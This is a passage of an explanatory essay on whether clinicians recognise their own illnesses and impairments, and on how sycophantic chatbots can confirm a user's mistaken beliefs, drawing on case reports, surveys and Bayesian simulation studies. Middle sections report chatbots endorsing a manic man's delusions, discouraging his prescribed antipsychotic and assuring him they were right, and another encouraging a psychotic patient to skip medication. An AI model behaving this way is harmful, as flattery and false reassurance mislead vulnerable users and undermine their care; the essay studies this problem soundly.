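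A larger meta-analysis, *Relationship of poor insight to neurocognition, social cognition, and psychiatric symptoms* (2020), covered 123 studies and 14,932 patients with schizophrenia. Poor insight correlated even more weakly with the six areas of cognition (−0.04 to −0.13). It correlated more strongly with the ability to work out what other people are thinking (−0.23) and with the severity of delusions and hallucinations (0.28).

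One of Nair's results gives slightly more support to the idea that ability helps. In seven studies with 466 patients, those with better memory and higher IQ tended to be less certain that their judgments were right (correlations of −0.14 to −0.23), but they were no more willing to reflect on whether they might be mistaken.

The evidence on Alzheimer's disease is mixed. *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (Zilli and Damasceno, 2007) found no correlation between awareness and education, but it studied only 21 patients, who averaged about five years of schooling, so it is weak evidence about people with medical degrees. Other dementia research found that people with more cognitive reserve tended to be more aware of their impairments. Cognitive reserve is the capacity to keep functioning despite brain damage, and researchers often estimate it from education or reading ability. Among Alzheimer's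 patients, though, Cacciamani and colleagues report that those with the worst memories rated themselves highest, and that anosognosia (unawareness of one's own impairment) often accompanies damage to *executive function*, the skills people use to plan, monitor themselves and change course. A professional who loses those skills becomes worse at checking her own work.

None of these studies measured domain expertise. A memory test doesn't show whether a patient knows what a delusion is or has treated people with delusions, and probably few of the patients were clinicians. No study appears to have directly tested whether psychiatrists, neurologists or other clinicians recognise their own psychosis, mania or dementia sooner than other patients do. The research does make it less plausible that expertise protects people through general mental ability, which has little connection with insight once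 someone is psychotic.

### Clinicians over 70

The closest evidence about working professionals comes from Yale New Haven Hospital, which began requiring cognitive tests for clinicians aged 70 or over who applied to renew their posts. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reports results for the first 141 people tested, 125 of whom were physicians, according to *Physicians and Cognitive Decline*. About 57% passed, and another 24% continued but had to be retested in a year because of small abnormalities. Eighteen (13%) had deficits likely to impair their ability to practise independently. These included problems with memory, executive function, visual analysis and processing speed.

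In Becker's Hospital Review's *Yale study sheds light on cognitive abilities of physicians over 70*, Leo Cooney said that nobody had previously raised concerns about any of the 18 with the hospital authorities. All 18 were applying to continue practising. After seeing the results, six retired and 12 agreed to practise under close supervision, according to The Hospitalist.

The hospital didn't report any measure of whether the 18 clinicians knew they were impaired. Some may have suspected a problem and kept quiet, or believed they could work around it. The sample also leaves out clinicians who noticed a decline and retired before they were due to be tested, so it can show failures of self-monitoring but not successes. It has no comparison group of older people in other occupations. A poor test result also doesn't show that a clinician harmed patients, and there is insufficient evidence that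 Yale's programme made patients safer, according to *A rationale and framework for addressing physician cognitive impairment*.

Results at other hospitals have varied. Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4% of 160 practitioners aged 70 and over. The University of Virginia's health system screened about 200 and significantly changed the practice of only four. KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup* quotes Rocco Orlando of Hartford, who said that doctors often insist they will know when it is time to stop, and that "it turns out not to be true". Thomas Gallagher, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Washington, said that doctors in decline are the last to know. Both men have long experience of such programmes, but they were giving their impressions.

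The 18 may have known about the problem, but neither they nor their colleagues had told the hospital. The hospital found out because it tested everyone who reached a certain age, whether or not anyone was worried about them.

### Checking your reasoning with the same reasoning

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of this problem. Adam Elga gave the example of a pilot who may be short of oxygen, and David Christensen developed the idea in his 2010 paper *Higher-Order Evidence*. Suppose a pilot works out that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then realises that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but often leaves people feeling fine. Her altitude is *higher-order evidence*, which bears on whether she has reasoned well about her other evidence and not on how much fuel she has.

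The pilot could do the sum again. That would catch a random slip, since she is unlikely to make the same one twice. But if hypoxia has distorted her reasoning, she will probably get the sum wrong again and be just as satisfied with it. Feeling clear-headed is also weak evidence that she is healthy. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she is hypoxic, and that 95% of hypoxic pilots feel clear-headed, compared with 99% of healthy ones. If she feels clear-headed, the probability that she is hypoxic falls only to 29%. Now suppose she uses a fingertip blood-oxygen meter instead, which gives a normal reading for 95% of healthy pilots but only 5% of hypoxic ones. A normal reading would lower the probability from 30% to about 2%.

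In one of Christensen's examples, a medical resident diagnoses a patient, and a nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. He knows how badly sleep deprivation affects reasoning, so he becomes less confident in the diagnosis. His expertise helps him here, since someone who had never learned about sleep deprivation might have ignored the nurse's remark. Christensen thinks that taking such a warning seriously requires people to set aside their original reasoning to some extent, even if it was flawless. Other philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, doubt that someone who has reasoned correctly must give up her conclusion because of evidence that she might have made a mistake. But the resident can't tell from the inside whether he reasoned correctly, so this objection doesn't help him decide what to do.

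She can escape the problem by relying on something that hypoxia doesn't affect, such as the oxygen meter or a healthy co-pilot. She can also follow a rule set in advance. American pilots must use extra oxygen whenever the cabin pressure is equivalent to an altitude above 14,000 feet, however well they feel. Yale's age threshold worked the same way. Expertise could help most in choosing such rules. While she is well, a psychiatrist with bipolar disorder can decide to call her own doctor after any two nights of little sleep, and she probably knows better than most patients which warning signs to choose.

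Anosognosia is worse than the pilot's predicament in one respect, because the pilot accepts the warning and wonders what to do about it, while a patient may dismiss it. When Lipska's husband and oncologist gave her outside evidence, she concluded that they were the ones who were confused. A rule therefore has to be hard for the impaired person to override, which usually means someone else must be able to act on it.

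Outside evidence can sometimes restore awareness. Some therapists film paralysed patients and show them the recording, so that they see themselves as another person would. Gainotti's review describes a man who became aware of his paralysis this way but was so distressed that he later tried to avoid the sessions. It also describes research in which patients became more aware of their paralysis when an examiner told them they had done something wrong, but not when the examiner praised them.

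### When the outside check is a chatbot

A chatbot doesn't share its user's lack of sleep or swollen frontal lobe, but it can still fail as the independent check that the pilot needs. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a manic man who used one as a check. He was in his thirties and had no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, he slept for a total of about five hours over six nights and came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected. He talked at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and later gave the psychiatrists a transcript.

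The chatbot sensibly suggested that he get enough sleep and not leave his job without a plan. But it mostly endorsed his beliefs, telling him, for example, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked why he was in hospital, it replied that other people could mistake his awakening for mania. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed, and he refused it partly because of that advice. He also asked whether its answers were correct, and it assured him that they were.

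When the man asked what mania is, the chatbot answered that people with mania usually lose insight, and that he was checking in and wanting care, which it called strength. In effect, it treated his question as evidence against the diagnosis, which was a mistake because insight comes in degrees. He knew that he wasn't sleeping and was curious about mania, yet his doctors found that he lacked the capacity to consent to admission and detained him under mental health law. He wrote afterwards that he had believed he was thinking more clearly than ever.

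Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and say they can't determine how much the chatbot contributed, if at all. The man improved over several weeks in which he stopped taking drugs, slept, had treatment and stayed off ChatGPT, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one of these. He later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested that he speak to a doctor. GPT-4o is also now an old model. The transcript is still stronger evidence than most press accounts of such cases, because it records what the chatbot wrote while he was ill.

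*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes another case of a chatbot interfering with treatment, in which it agreed with a 19-year-old with psychosis that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his medication. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in Denmark searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Neither the manic man nor the 19-year-old is described as a clinician, but doctors in California have written about a medical professional who became psychotic while using ChatGPT.

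A clinician's professional vocabulary could make her impairment harder for a chatbot to detect, though this is an inference that no study appears to have tested. The man in Shah and Morrin's report asked about parallel universes and whether he had "completed life", which should have alerted any careful reader. A psychiatrist in early mania might instead report a reduced need for sleep and elevated mood, and add that her insight is intact and she has ruled out a manic episode. If a chatbot could mistake a layman's question about mania for insight, it would make the same mistake more easily with her message.

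People can keep their technical knowledge after their judgment has begun to fail. KFF Health News describes a 78-year-old cancer surgeon who hesitated in the operating room until assistants prompted him. Tests found mild cognitive impairment, but the director of the programme that assessed him said he had kept a lifetime of knowledge. His typed messages to a chatbot would have shown his knowledge but not his hesitation. Similarly, Lipska's family and doctors could see the hair dye and her behaviour, but a chatbot would have had only her account, in which nothing was wrong.

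An expert's vocabulary might also help a model recognize that she is impaired. A psychiatrist who reports four nights of reduced sleep, racing thoughts and a sudden plan to sell her practice has described the symptoms of mania more precisely than most patients could. A model that gave those details more weight than her conclusion would have good reason to question that conclusion. The risk is greatest if she leaves the details out because she has already decided they don't matter.

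## How well do health professionals judge and treat their own illnesses?

Most illnesses don't damage the judgment needed to recognise them. A physician with chest pain can usually think as clearly about her own heart as about anyone else's. She knows which symptoms are dangerous, can often get tests and medicines quickly, and feels the pain herself instead of relying on someone's description of it. But she lacks some of what makes her good at diagnosing other people.

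### What a doctor loses by being her own patient

Suppose the physician who mistook a heart problem for reflux later gets the same burning pain herself. She has had heartburn before, so she thinks of reflux first. People tend to stay too close to their first idea as later evidence comes in, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Anchoring also affects her diagnoses of patients, but she takes their histories, examines them and hears answers she didn't expect. When she diagnoses herself, nobody examines her, and she asks only the questions that occur to someone who already suspects reflux.

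She also has more at stake. She can treat reflux with an antacid, but a suspected heart attack means a night in hospital and a cancelled clinic. She may also feel foolish in front of her colleagues if it turns out to be reflux. In surveys, doctors and medical students describe feeling uncomfortable as patients, worrying about confidentiality and feeling pressure to keep working. Among Irish trainee GPs, 65% felt unable to take time off when they were ill.

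Many doctors ask a friend or colleague for an informal opinion. Young British doctors with mental or neurological problems did this more often than they arranged a formal consultation. But the friend usually hears a summary from someone who has already made the diagnosis ("it's only reflux, could you prescribe something?"). A friend who agrees without doing an examination may be giving false confirmation, much as a chatbot would. A formal appointment doesn't always solve the problem, since 13% of British GPs who had seen a doctor reported a less thorough examination.

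### How accurately do doctors rate themselves?

A doctor who knew the limits of her skill would know when to ask for help. In *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) found 17 studies that compared clinicians' ratings of their own competence with an outside measure, such as an exam or an observed procedure. Of the 20 comparisons in these studies, 13 showed little, no or an inverse relation between self-ratings and the outside measure, and seven showed a positive one.

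In one of the studies, 93 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants injected a model of a knee, and the more confident ones tended to do slightly worse (a correlation of −0.25). In another, 17 British GPs with extra training in children's palliative care recognised the gaps in their biomedical knowledge but missed eight of their 11 most important learning needs, in areas such as ethics and communication. But American doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox were better at it. Davis and colleagues suggest that doctors may judge themselves better in such highly specialised areas, which would fit the idea that expertise is narrow.

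One of the seven positive results is doubtful. It comes from a Canadian study of how well doctors detect depression and anxiety, but the review also reports that the doctors who rated themselves as more sensitive to patients' emotions were less accurate. Several of the studies found that the least skilled doctors assessed themselves worst. Some of that pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people selected for very low scores will tend to have rated themselves closer to average.

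Most of the studies were small, and many participants were still in training. More importantly, the studies tested how well doctors judged their own competence, not whether they could recognise their own illnesses. The review also doesn't show that doctors are worse at judging their competence than other people. It cites an analysis of students in several professional fields, including law and engineering, whose self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.39 with outside ratings.

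In *An Interactive Individualized Intervention to Promote Behavioral Change to Increase Personal Well-Being*, Shanafelt, Kaups and colleagues (2014) asked 1,150 American surgeons to estimate how their well-being compared with that of other physicians. The surgeons then answered seven questions about burnout, depression, fatigue and quality of life, and learned how their scores compared with national figures for physicians. About 24% scored in the bottom 30% of physicians, but only 2% had placed themselves there. Of the 275 low scorers, 194 (70.5%) had thought their well-being was average or better.

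Random error can't easily explain this, because it should have affected both ends of the scale. Of the 332 surgeons with the best possible score, only 40 had rated themselves average or worse. This suggests the surgeons were too optimistic. Their scores came from their own answers, so they must have known they were tired or low, but they misjudged what was normal. Shanafelt and colleagues suggest that burnout is so common among physicians that some of them regard severe distress as part of the job. Professional experience might therefore make a symptom easier to dismiss.

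After seeing their results, 46.6% of the surgeons said they were considering at least one change, such as reducing fatigue or improving their work-life balance. Surgeons with lower scores were more likely to say so. An outside standard seems to have helped, although the researchers didn't check whether anyone changed. Only about 14% of the surgeons they contacted took part, and two of the researchers had a potential financial interest in the questionnaire.

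### How common is self-treatment?

Many doctors and medical students treat themselves. In about three-quarters of the 27 studies of self-treatment published between 1990 and 2009, more than half of the participants reported it. The figures ranged from 12% to 99%, partly because the studies measured different things. Taking an antibiotic from the sample cupboard is much less risky than managing one's own heart disease. In an Australian survey, 90% of doctors considered it acceptable to treat their own acute conditions, but only 25% said the same of chronic ones.

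More recently, 52% of Israeli physicians who answered a survey said they had started treating themselves with a medication in the previous year, though fewer than one in ten of those invited replied. In *A survey of physicians' perceptions of their health care needs*, 63% of 141 doctors at a large continuing education conference on primary care said they had resorted to diagnosing and treating themselves, and 53% had difficulty getting care. Some doctors may therefore treat themselves because they have trouble seeing another doctor, rather than because they are confident they don't need one.

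Specialists sometimes treat themselves for conditions they treat in others. In a survey of American psychiatrists, about 16% had treated themselves for depression, and 43% said they would medicate themselves if they had mild or moderate depression. Psychiatrists know the drugs and diagnostic criteria better than almost anyone, but depression can make people hopeless about treatment, and a psychiatrist who treats herself has no other clinician to notice if she gets worse.

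Writers on self-prescribing often warn that it delays diagnosis. This is plausible, since someone who keeps taking antacids for heart pain will see a cardiologist later. However, surveys of how many doctors treat themselves can't show how often this happens. To measure the delay, researchers would have to compare doctors with other patients who have the same disease, and count how often a doctor's knowledge led her to seek help sooner.

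### What does medical knowledge do for doctors as patients?

Economists have compared doctors with other people on the care they receive and on their health, and the results are more favourable to expertise. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied first births in California and Texas. Obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal delivery, which gives them a financial reason to recommend surgery when the medical case is unclear. A mother who is a doctor is better able to tell whether she needs the surgery.

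In California, Johnson and Rehavi compared 3,286 births to physicians with births in other families in which at least one parent had a college degree. They also separated hospitals owned by a health maintenance organisation (HMO), a type of insurer, from the rest. The HMO bore the cost of surgery and paid nearly all its doctors a salary, so its hospitals had a reason to perform fewer caesareans. The unadjusted caesarean rates were as follows:

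| Mother | Other hospitals | HMO-owned hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Not a physician | 29.1% | 26.1% |

Outside the HMO's hospitals, physicians were about 2.1 percentage points (7%) less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. The difference came entirely from operations that their doctors decided on after labour had begun. Among other mothers, caesareans were almost 5 percentage points less common in the HMO's hospitals than elsewhere, but physicians' rates were about the same in both settings after adjusting for medical risk and background. This suggests that physicians were less affected by the hospital's incentives, rather than simply averse to surgery.

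Physicians also had better results outside the HMO's hospitals. About 8.9% of all mothers had serious tears and 4.5% had infections, and physicians' rates were more than a percentage point lower for each. In Texas, Johnson and Rehavi could identify the specialties of most physician parents. Mothers in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery had caesarean rates about 4 points below those of non-physicians, compared with about 1 point for physicians in other fields. A doctor's status in the hospital is unlikely to explain this difference, because a geriatrician should then have received much the same treatment as a paediatrician. This is good evidence that domain expertise helps, especially within the domain.

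The expert patient may not even have to object. In Johnson and Rehavi's mathematical model, an informed patient refuses surgery she doesn't need and thinks less of the obstetrician for recommending it. Let *p* be the obstetrician's estimate of the chance that a patient is informed, and π the extra profit from a caesarean. In the simplest version, the obstetrician recommends surgery at a level of medical need that is lower than the best level by:

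(1 − *p*)π / 2*p*

If the obstetrician puts the chance that the patient is informed at 25%, the threshold falls by 1.5π. At 75%, it falls by about 0.17π, one-ninth as much. A physician who is a patient may therefore be protected partly by what her obstetrician expects her to know.

However, each of these mothers was examined by another doctor, and used her own knowledge to check that doctor's recommendation rather than to diagnose herself. This is closer to an AI proposing an answer that conflicts with the expert's own than to an AI confirming a false belief the expert already holds.

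### Why other studies point the other way

Knowledge seems to have made much less difference in the American military. *A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 study in which Frakes, Gruber and Jena compared military physicians with other military personnel. The physicians were only slightly more likely to receive high-value care and to avoid low-value care, which health policy experts consider to have little benefit. If ignorance were the main reason for poor choices about care, the physicians should have done much better.

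Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives in Sweden followed official guidelines on prescription drugs less often than other people did. They used records for the whole population to measure how often patients followed 63 guidelines, such as taking statins after a heart attack or avoiding certain antidepressants in pregnancy. After adjusting for differences such as income and education, they estimated that doctors and their relatives followed the guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for everyone else. The gap was larger for the doctors themselves.

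The doctors weren't necessarily wrong, since a guideline is a general rule and a doctor may know that it doesn't suit her case. The gap was somewhat larger for guidelines with weaker evidence behind them, which suggests that some of the departures were well informed. It was largest for antibiotics, where the guidelines exist partly to slow the spread of drug resistance. A doctor who takes a broader antibiotic than recommended may be putting her own recovery ahead of public health rather than acting on a false belief.

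However, the gap remained even for guidelines with strong evidence, and Finkelstein and colleagues accept that overconfidence could partly explain it. They cite other research in which patients did worse when their doctors departed from prescribing guidelines, but their own study didn't measure whether the departures harmed anyone. The records didn't identify who wrote each prescription, so the researchers couldn't distinguish doctors who prescribed for themselves from those who persuaded a colleague to do it.

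Two of the same researchers reported a more encouraging result in *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise* (Chen, Persson and Polyakova, 2022), which examined whether Swedes benefit from having a doctor in the family. Families with doctors differ from other families in many ways, so the researchers compared the families of applicants who won and lost lotteries for places at medical school, which should otherwise have been similar. They also used differences in when people received their medical degrees. Results from both methods suggested that having a doctor in the family leads relatives to take more preventive measures, improves their physical health and lengthens their lives.

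Chen and colleagues estimate that giving everyone in Sweden the same advantage would close 18% of the gap in mortality between richer and poorer people. In the 2019 version of the paper, they also list higher vaccination rates among adolescents, less exposure to tobacco before birth and better adherence to medication. Better adherence doesn't necessarily contradict the guideline study, because many of the 63 guidelines advise against a drug. A patient could take every pill her doctor prescribed and still break one of those guidelines.

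The Swedish lotteries are the strongest of these designs for establishing cause and effect, but their result concerns doctors' relatives. A doctor who urges her father to get his chest pain checked has both medical knowledge and an outside view. She isn't relying on his first idea about the cause, and she doesn't share his embarrassment about making a fuss. When the pain is her own, she still has the knowledge but loses the outside view. The guideline gap is larger among doctors themselves, which is consistent with this, though they may also have had better reasons than their relatives for departing from the guidelines.

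Medical knowledge seems to help patients most when it counters someone else's mistake or self-interest, or when a doctor applies it to another person. It helps less when patients only need to follow a simple rule, and can even make them less likely to follow it. None of these studies isolates cases where doctors misdiagnosed themselves, so they can't show how readily doctors would give up such a mistake.

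### Partial knowledge and the bromide case

Someone with a little training may know enough to form a theory about his health but not enough to see its dangers. In 2025 the physicians Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk reported the case of a man who had studied some nutrition at college and followed a diet plan influenced by a chatbot. He took sodium bromide and developed bromism, or bromide poisoning. Bromide is chemically similar to the chloride in table salt, but too much of it can cause psychosis, as it did here.

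How much the chatbot contributed is unclear. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, write that he took the bromide at a chatbot's suggestion, but the title of the original report describes his illness only as "influenced by" the use of AI. Recommending bromide as something to eat is very different from mentioning it as a substitute for chloride in some other context. It would also matter whether he said what he wanted the substance for and whether the chatbot warned him.

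The man wasn't an expert in the sense used here, because a few college courses don't provide years of practice with feedback. His case therefore isn't evidence that a dietitian or toxicologist would fail to protect herself. A single case also can't show that partial knowledge is more dangerous than none, but this one does suggest how partial knowledge and a chatbot's answers could combine to cause harm. A person with no interest in nutrition probably wouldn't have thought of such an experiment, and a toxicologist would have recognised bromide as a poison whatever the chatbot wrote.

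Lay patients already use chatbots to diagnose themselves. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace et al., 2026) cites a survey of 1,200 psychologists in which 30% said patients had used AI to diagnose themselves before seeking professional help. It also describes a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 63% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Doctors may use chatbots differently, but privacy is one of their main reasons for treating themselves. They can also consult a chatbot in the middle of a shift, without having to become a colleague's patient.

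For the physician with chest pain, the model's response could depend heavily on how she began the conversation. If she opened with "I think I have reflux", a sycophantic model could accept her diagnosis and help her choose an antacid. A more useful model would ask what a colleague would ask any patient with her symptoms, and tell her to get an electrocardiogram and a blood test even if she was sure it was heartburn. It would also have to send her to someone who could examine her.

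## Why can agreement mislead even a careful reasoner?

An agreeable chatbot could mislead the physician who blames her own chest pain on reflux even if she isn't tired, embarrassed or anxious to avoid a night in hospital, because she might be reasoning well from evidence that the chatbot picked to suit her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explain mathematically how this can happen. Both assume a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, so their results don't depend on laziness or wishful thinking.

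### A simulated conversation

Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who talks to a chatbot about a claim that is either true or false, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view. She picks it in proportion to her beliefs, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time and voices doubts the other 30%.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
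3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the view she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The chatbot validates whichever view she has just expressed. It can't tell which view is true, and it has no goal of convincing her of any particular one.

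In this model, a *catastrophic delusional spiral* occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. The user starts undecided, at 50%. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting.

The first case is a naive user, who takes every reply to be impartial. When the chatbot was impartial, she almost never spiralled. A sycophancy rate of 10% produced significantly more spirals, and at 100%, half of all conversations ended in one. At 100%, the replies contain no information about the world, so the view she becomes certain of depends mainly on which one she happened to voice early on.

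For a rough real-world figure, Chandra and colleagues cite a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy rates of 50 to 70% in leading models. Those rates probably overstate the danger, because models in the same test switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases, according to Batista and Griffiths.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, whatever the user had said. The naive user spiralled less often with this chatbot than with the sycophantic one at every setting above zero. Random falsehoods can mislead her, but they aren't selected to reinforce her growing doubts.

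### How many confirmations does it take?

A fact that points towards the falsehood would turn up 60% of the time if the falsehood were true and 40% of the time if it weren't. When the naive user hears one, she therefore multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A fact pointing the other way divides them by 1.5. What matters is the net number of confirmations, *n*:

odds on the falsehood = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

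Confidence of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The number of confirmations she needs depends on where she starts:

| Starting belief | Starting odds on the falsehood | Net confirmations needed | Odds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of the truth | 1 to 9 | 17 | 109 to 1 |
| Undecided | 1 to 1 | 12 | 130 to 1 |
| 90% sure of the falsehood | 9 to 1 | 6 | 103 to 1 |

The starting belief matters even more than the table suggests, because it also affects what the chatbot validates. Someone who is 90% sure of the truth will mostly state the truth, and the chatbot will confirm it. If every reply is sycophantic, the rules of the simulation imply that she will spiral into the falsehood in fewer than one conversation in 4,000. Someone who starts 90% sure of the falsehood will almost always end up certain of it.

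Domain expertise helps a great deal if it gives the user a correct belief to start with, as it usually does. It hurts when she is confident and wrong. The physician who is 90% sure of reflux would become nearly certain after six agreeable replies, while an undecided patient would need twelve. The exact numbers depend on settings that Chandra and colleagues chose for plausibility, but under any settings, a user who starts out more confident in a mistake needs less confirmation to become nearly certain of it.

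### Would honesty or a warning prevent it?

Chandra and colleagues tested two obvious remedies, and both helped, but neither solved the problem. The first barred the chatbot from inventing anything. It could still choose which of its two facts to mention. When the user has voiced the falsehood, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of those facts supports her, whereas an impartial chatbot would mention a supporting fact only 40% of the time. With five facts, the chance would rise from 64% to 92%, and a medical question usually involves more than five. Spirals became rarer under this rule, but they still increased with sycophancy, and the increase was significant from a sycophancy rate of 10%.

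The second remedy was to warn the user. The informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth of the claim together. She spiralled much less often than the naive user at every setting. But at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50%, she still spiralled significantly more often than she did with an impartial chatbot.

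Even a careful user remains at risk. If a chatbot is sycophantic a third of the time and she keeps voicing a false belief, it supports her in all of its sycophantic replies and, by chance, in 40% of its impartial ones, or 60% overall. An impartial chatbot would also support her 60% of the time if her belief were true, so she can't tell the two situations apart by counting how often the chatbot agrees.

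Heavier sycophancy is easier to spot. At a sycophancy rate of 90%, the chatbot would support the user 94% of the time, far more often than an impartial one would, whether she was right or wrong. She would conclude that its replies were weak evidence and stay close to her original belief. In the simulations, the informed user's risk fell once the rate reached about 60%.

When Chandra and colleagues combined the two remedies, the informed user did worse with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up. They suspect that selective truth-telling is harder to detect statistically than fabrication. They compare the user to a judge who fully knows a prosecutor's strategy but still convicts more often because of it.

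By Bayes' rule, an informed user who starts undecided and has an accurate picture of how the chatbot might behave will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her picture of the chatbot is wrong. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small risks matter when so many people use chatbots, quoting OpenAI head Sam Altman's point that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

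Real people don't reason this well. Chandra and colleagues mention two men, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect during their own spirals that their chatbots were flattering them, and who carried on regardless. (A later section covers whether knowing more about AI helps in practice.)

An informed user could do better by testing the chatbot. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) suggest starting several separate conversations from a nearly neutral position, leaning slightly one way or the other, and checking whether the chatbot's evidence shifts to match. A physician can do this well because she can plausibly present the same patient once as a probable case of reflux and once as a probable heart attack.

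### Evidence that fits the guess

The user in those simulations had only two possibilities to consider. Batista and Griffiths consider someone with many possible explanations for a pattern. She has seen a little evidence, tells the chatbot which explanation she favours, and asks for more examples. An honest source would give her examples drawn from the world, and as they accumulated she would come to favour the explanation that best matched the world. A sycophantic chatbot gives her the examples she would expect if her explanation were right.

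If she treats these as ordinary evidence, we can work out her average belief in any explanation *h* after she has seen one example *d*:

Σ*d* [ *p*(*d*|*h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ*h′* *p*(*d*|*h′*) *p*(*h′*) ] × [ Σ*h\** *p*(*d*|*h\**) *p*(*h\**) ] = *p*(*h*)

The first bracket is Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that the chatbot produces example *d*, given that the user names explanation *h\** with probability *p*(*h\**). It is the same sum as the denominator in the first bracket, so the two cancel. This leaves *p*(*h*), her belief before she asked, so on average she has learned nothing.

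Individual users still become more confident. Imagine 100 physicians who each think a patient's pain is 70% likely to come from the heart and 30% likely to be reflux. Seventy tell a chatbot they suspect the heart and 30 tell it they suspect reflux, and each then receives a long series of examples that fit what they said. At the end, 70 are sure it's the heart and 30 are sure it's reflux, but as a group they are no more accurate than when they started.

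Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people recruited online, using a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. A typical guess might be "even numbers going up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule, so the participant can't tell from it which is right.

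The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions for different groups:

| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions about sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, the chatbot praised participants' thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% found the rule.

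People who used the ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses, and both groups became more confident. Batista and Griffiths conclude that the ordinary chatbot's behaviour amounts to confirmation. People who saw random examples found the right rule five times as often. They also became much less confident, which was appropriate because seven in ten still had the wrong rule.

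Some of the comparisons are weaker than they appear in the table. The difference in discovery rates between confirming and contradicting sequences could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.14). The large gap between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was clearly significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. Even if a similar share gave no final guess and all would have failed, the discovery rate with random sequences would still have been about 25%.

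The puzzle was abstract, and little depended on the answer. Participants had no expertise to draw on and no source except the chatbot. But the same logic applies to the physician. A chatbot could truthfully list everything about her case that fits reflux, even though all of it also fits a heart attack.

### Do real users correct for flattery?

The best evidence against a general spiral comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the paper discussed earlier that tested 102 models. In its main experiment, about 1,500 Americans made decisions such as how much to invest in a fund or what tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning, and for some decisions they then talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning.

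If people had taken this at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have moved further apart, but they ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who hadn't used the chatbot. The conversations also made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

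According to the study, users expect some flattery and allow for it. In its mathematical model, the chatbot's message is an honest estimate plus a push toward the view the user already favors. The user subtracts the push she expects, so only unexpected flattery distorts her decision. This fits what happened when the researchers instructed the chatbot to make participants feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the two sides no longer moved measurably closer together.

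These results are compatible with the simulations. The average can improve even when a few people spiral, and Chandra and colleagues were counting such cases. The conversations were also short, and the participants had only just formed their leanings, so they resemble the undecided user more than a physician who has already made a diagnosis and told the patient. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that an ordinary chatbot's information often outweighs its flattery.

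### What could an expert add?

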